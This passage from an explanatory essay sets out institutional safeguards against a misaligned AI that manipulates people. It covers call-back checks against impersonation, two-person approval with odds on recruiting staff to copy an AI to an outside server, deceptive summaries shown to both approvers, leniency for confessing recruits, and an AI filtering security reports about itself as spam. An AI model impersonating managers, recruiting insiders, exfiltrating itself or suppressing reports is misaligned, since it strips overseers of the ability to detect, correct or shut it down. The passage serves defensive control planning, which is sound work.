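There is better evidence on teaching people about manipulative techniques in advance, known as inoculation. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite an analysis of 33 experiments with 37,075 people, in which inoculation made people better at telling reliable from unreliable information without making them distrust everything. But most such research used fixed material such as social media posts, and the briefings in the watchdog experiment showed no clear benefit in live conversation. In other studies that Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite, learning about emotional manipulation helped people recognise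 it, but helped them tell true from false only if they were also reminded to think about accuracy.

A misaligned AI might benefit from general distrust. People who trust no one will also ignore a researcher who has found real evidence against the AI, and they will struggle to agree to switch it off.

### Safeguards in institutions

Routine checks avoid much of this problem because nobody has to suspect a particular person. If a technician gets a message that appears to come from his manager, telling him to keep a server running, he can phone her on a number he already has. This takes a minute or two, so it makes sense only for important requests. The call would expose an AI impersonating the manager, but it wouldn't help if an AI had persuaded her to give the instruction.

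Requiring two people to approve a dangerous act makes recruitment much harder. Suppose 50 employees could each copy an AI to an outside server, and each independently has a 1 in 50 chance of being willing to. There is a 64% chance that at least one is willing, but only a 26% chance that at least two are. If the company also chooses the second approver at random, a willing employee's request will very likely go to someone who would refuse. The chance that a single attempt finds two willing people is then about 0.7%, and anyone who refuses is a witness to the attempt.

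Those numbers apply only if the two people judge independently. If both read the same AI's summary of the request, that AI could deceive both, so the second person should see the original request and talk to whoever made it. For the same reason, leaders need some human advisers with their own sources, not just several AIs. These precautions slow work down, and organisations under pressure tend to let the second approval become a formality.

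Recruited people also need a way to confess without severe punishment. Someone who has done an AI a few small favours may keep going because he fears punishment for the first one. Suppose he thinks he has a 20% chance of getting caught and losing 30 units, an expected loss of 6. If he would lose his job by confessing, and the job is worth 10 units to him, he will keep quiet. If the company promises that people who come forward early will keep their jobs, and he would lose only 1 unit through embarrassment, he has good reason to confess. Competition authorities use a similar method against price-fixing cartels, offering leniency to the first member that confesses.

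Such a promise would do little to sway an ally who believes in the AI's cause. It would help most with people who were deceived, flattered or short of money, and each person who came forward could reveal how the AI approached others. The reports have to reach a human directly, because if the company's AI sorts the security team's messages, it could mark a report about itself as spam.
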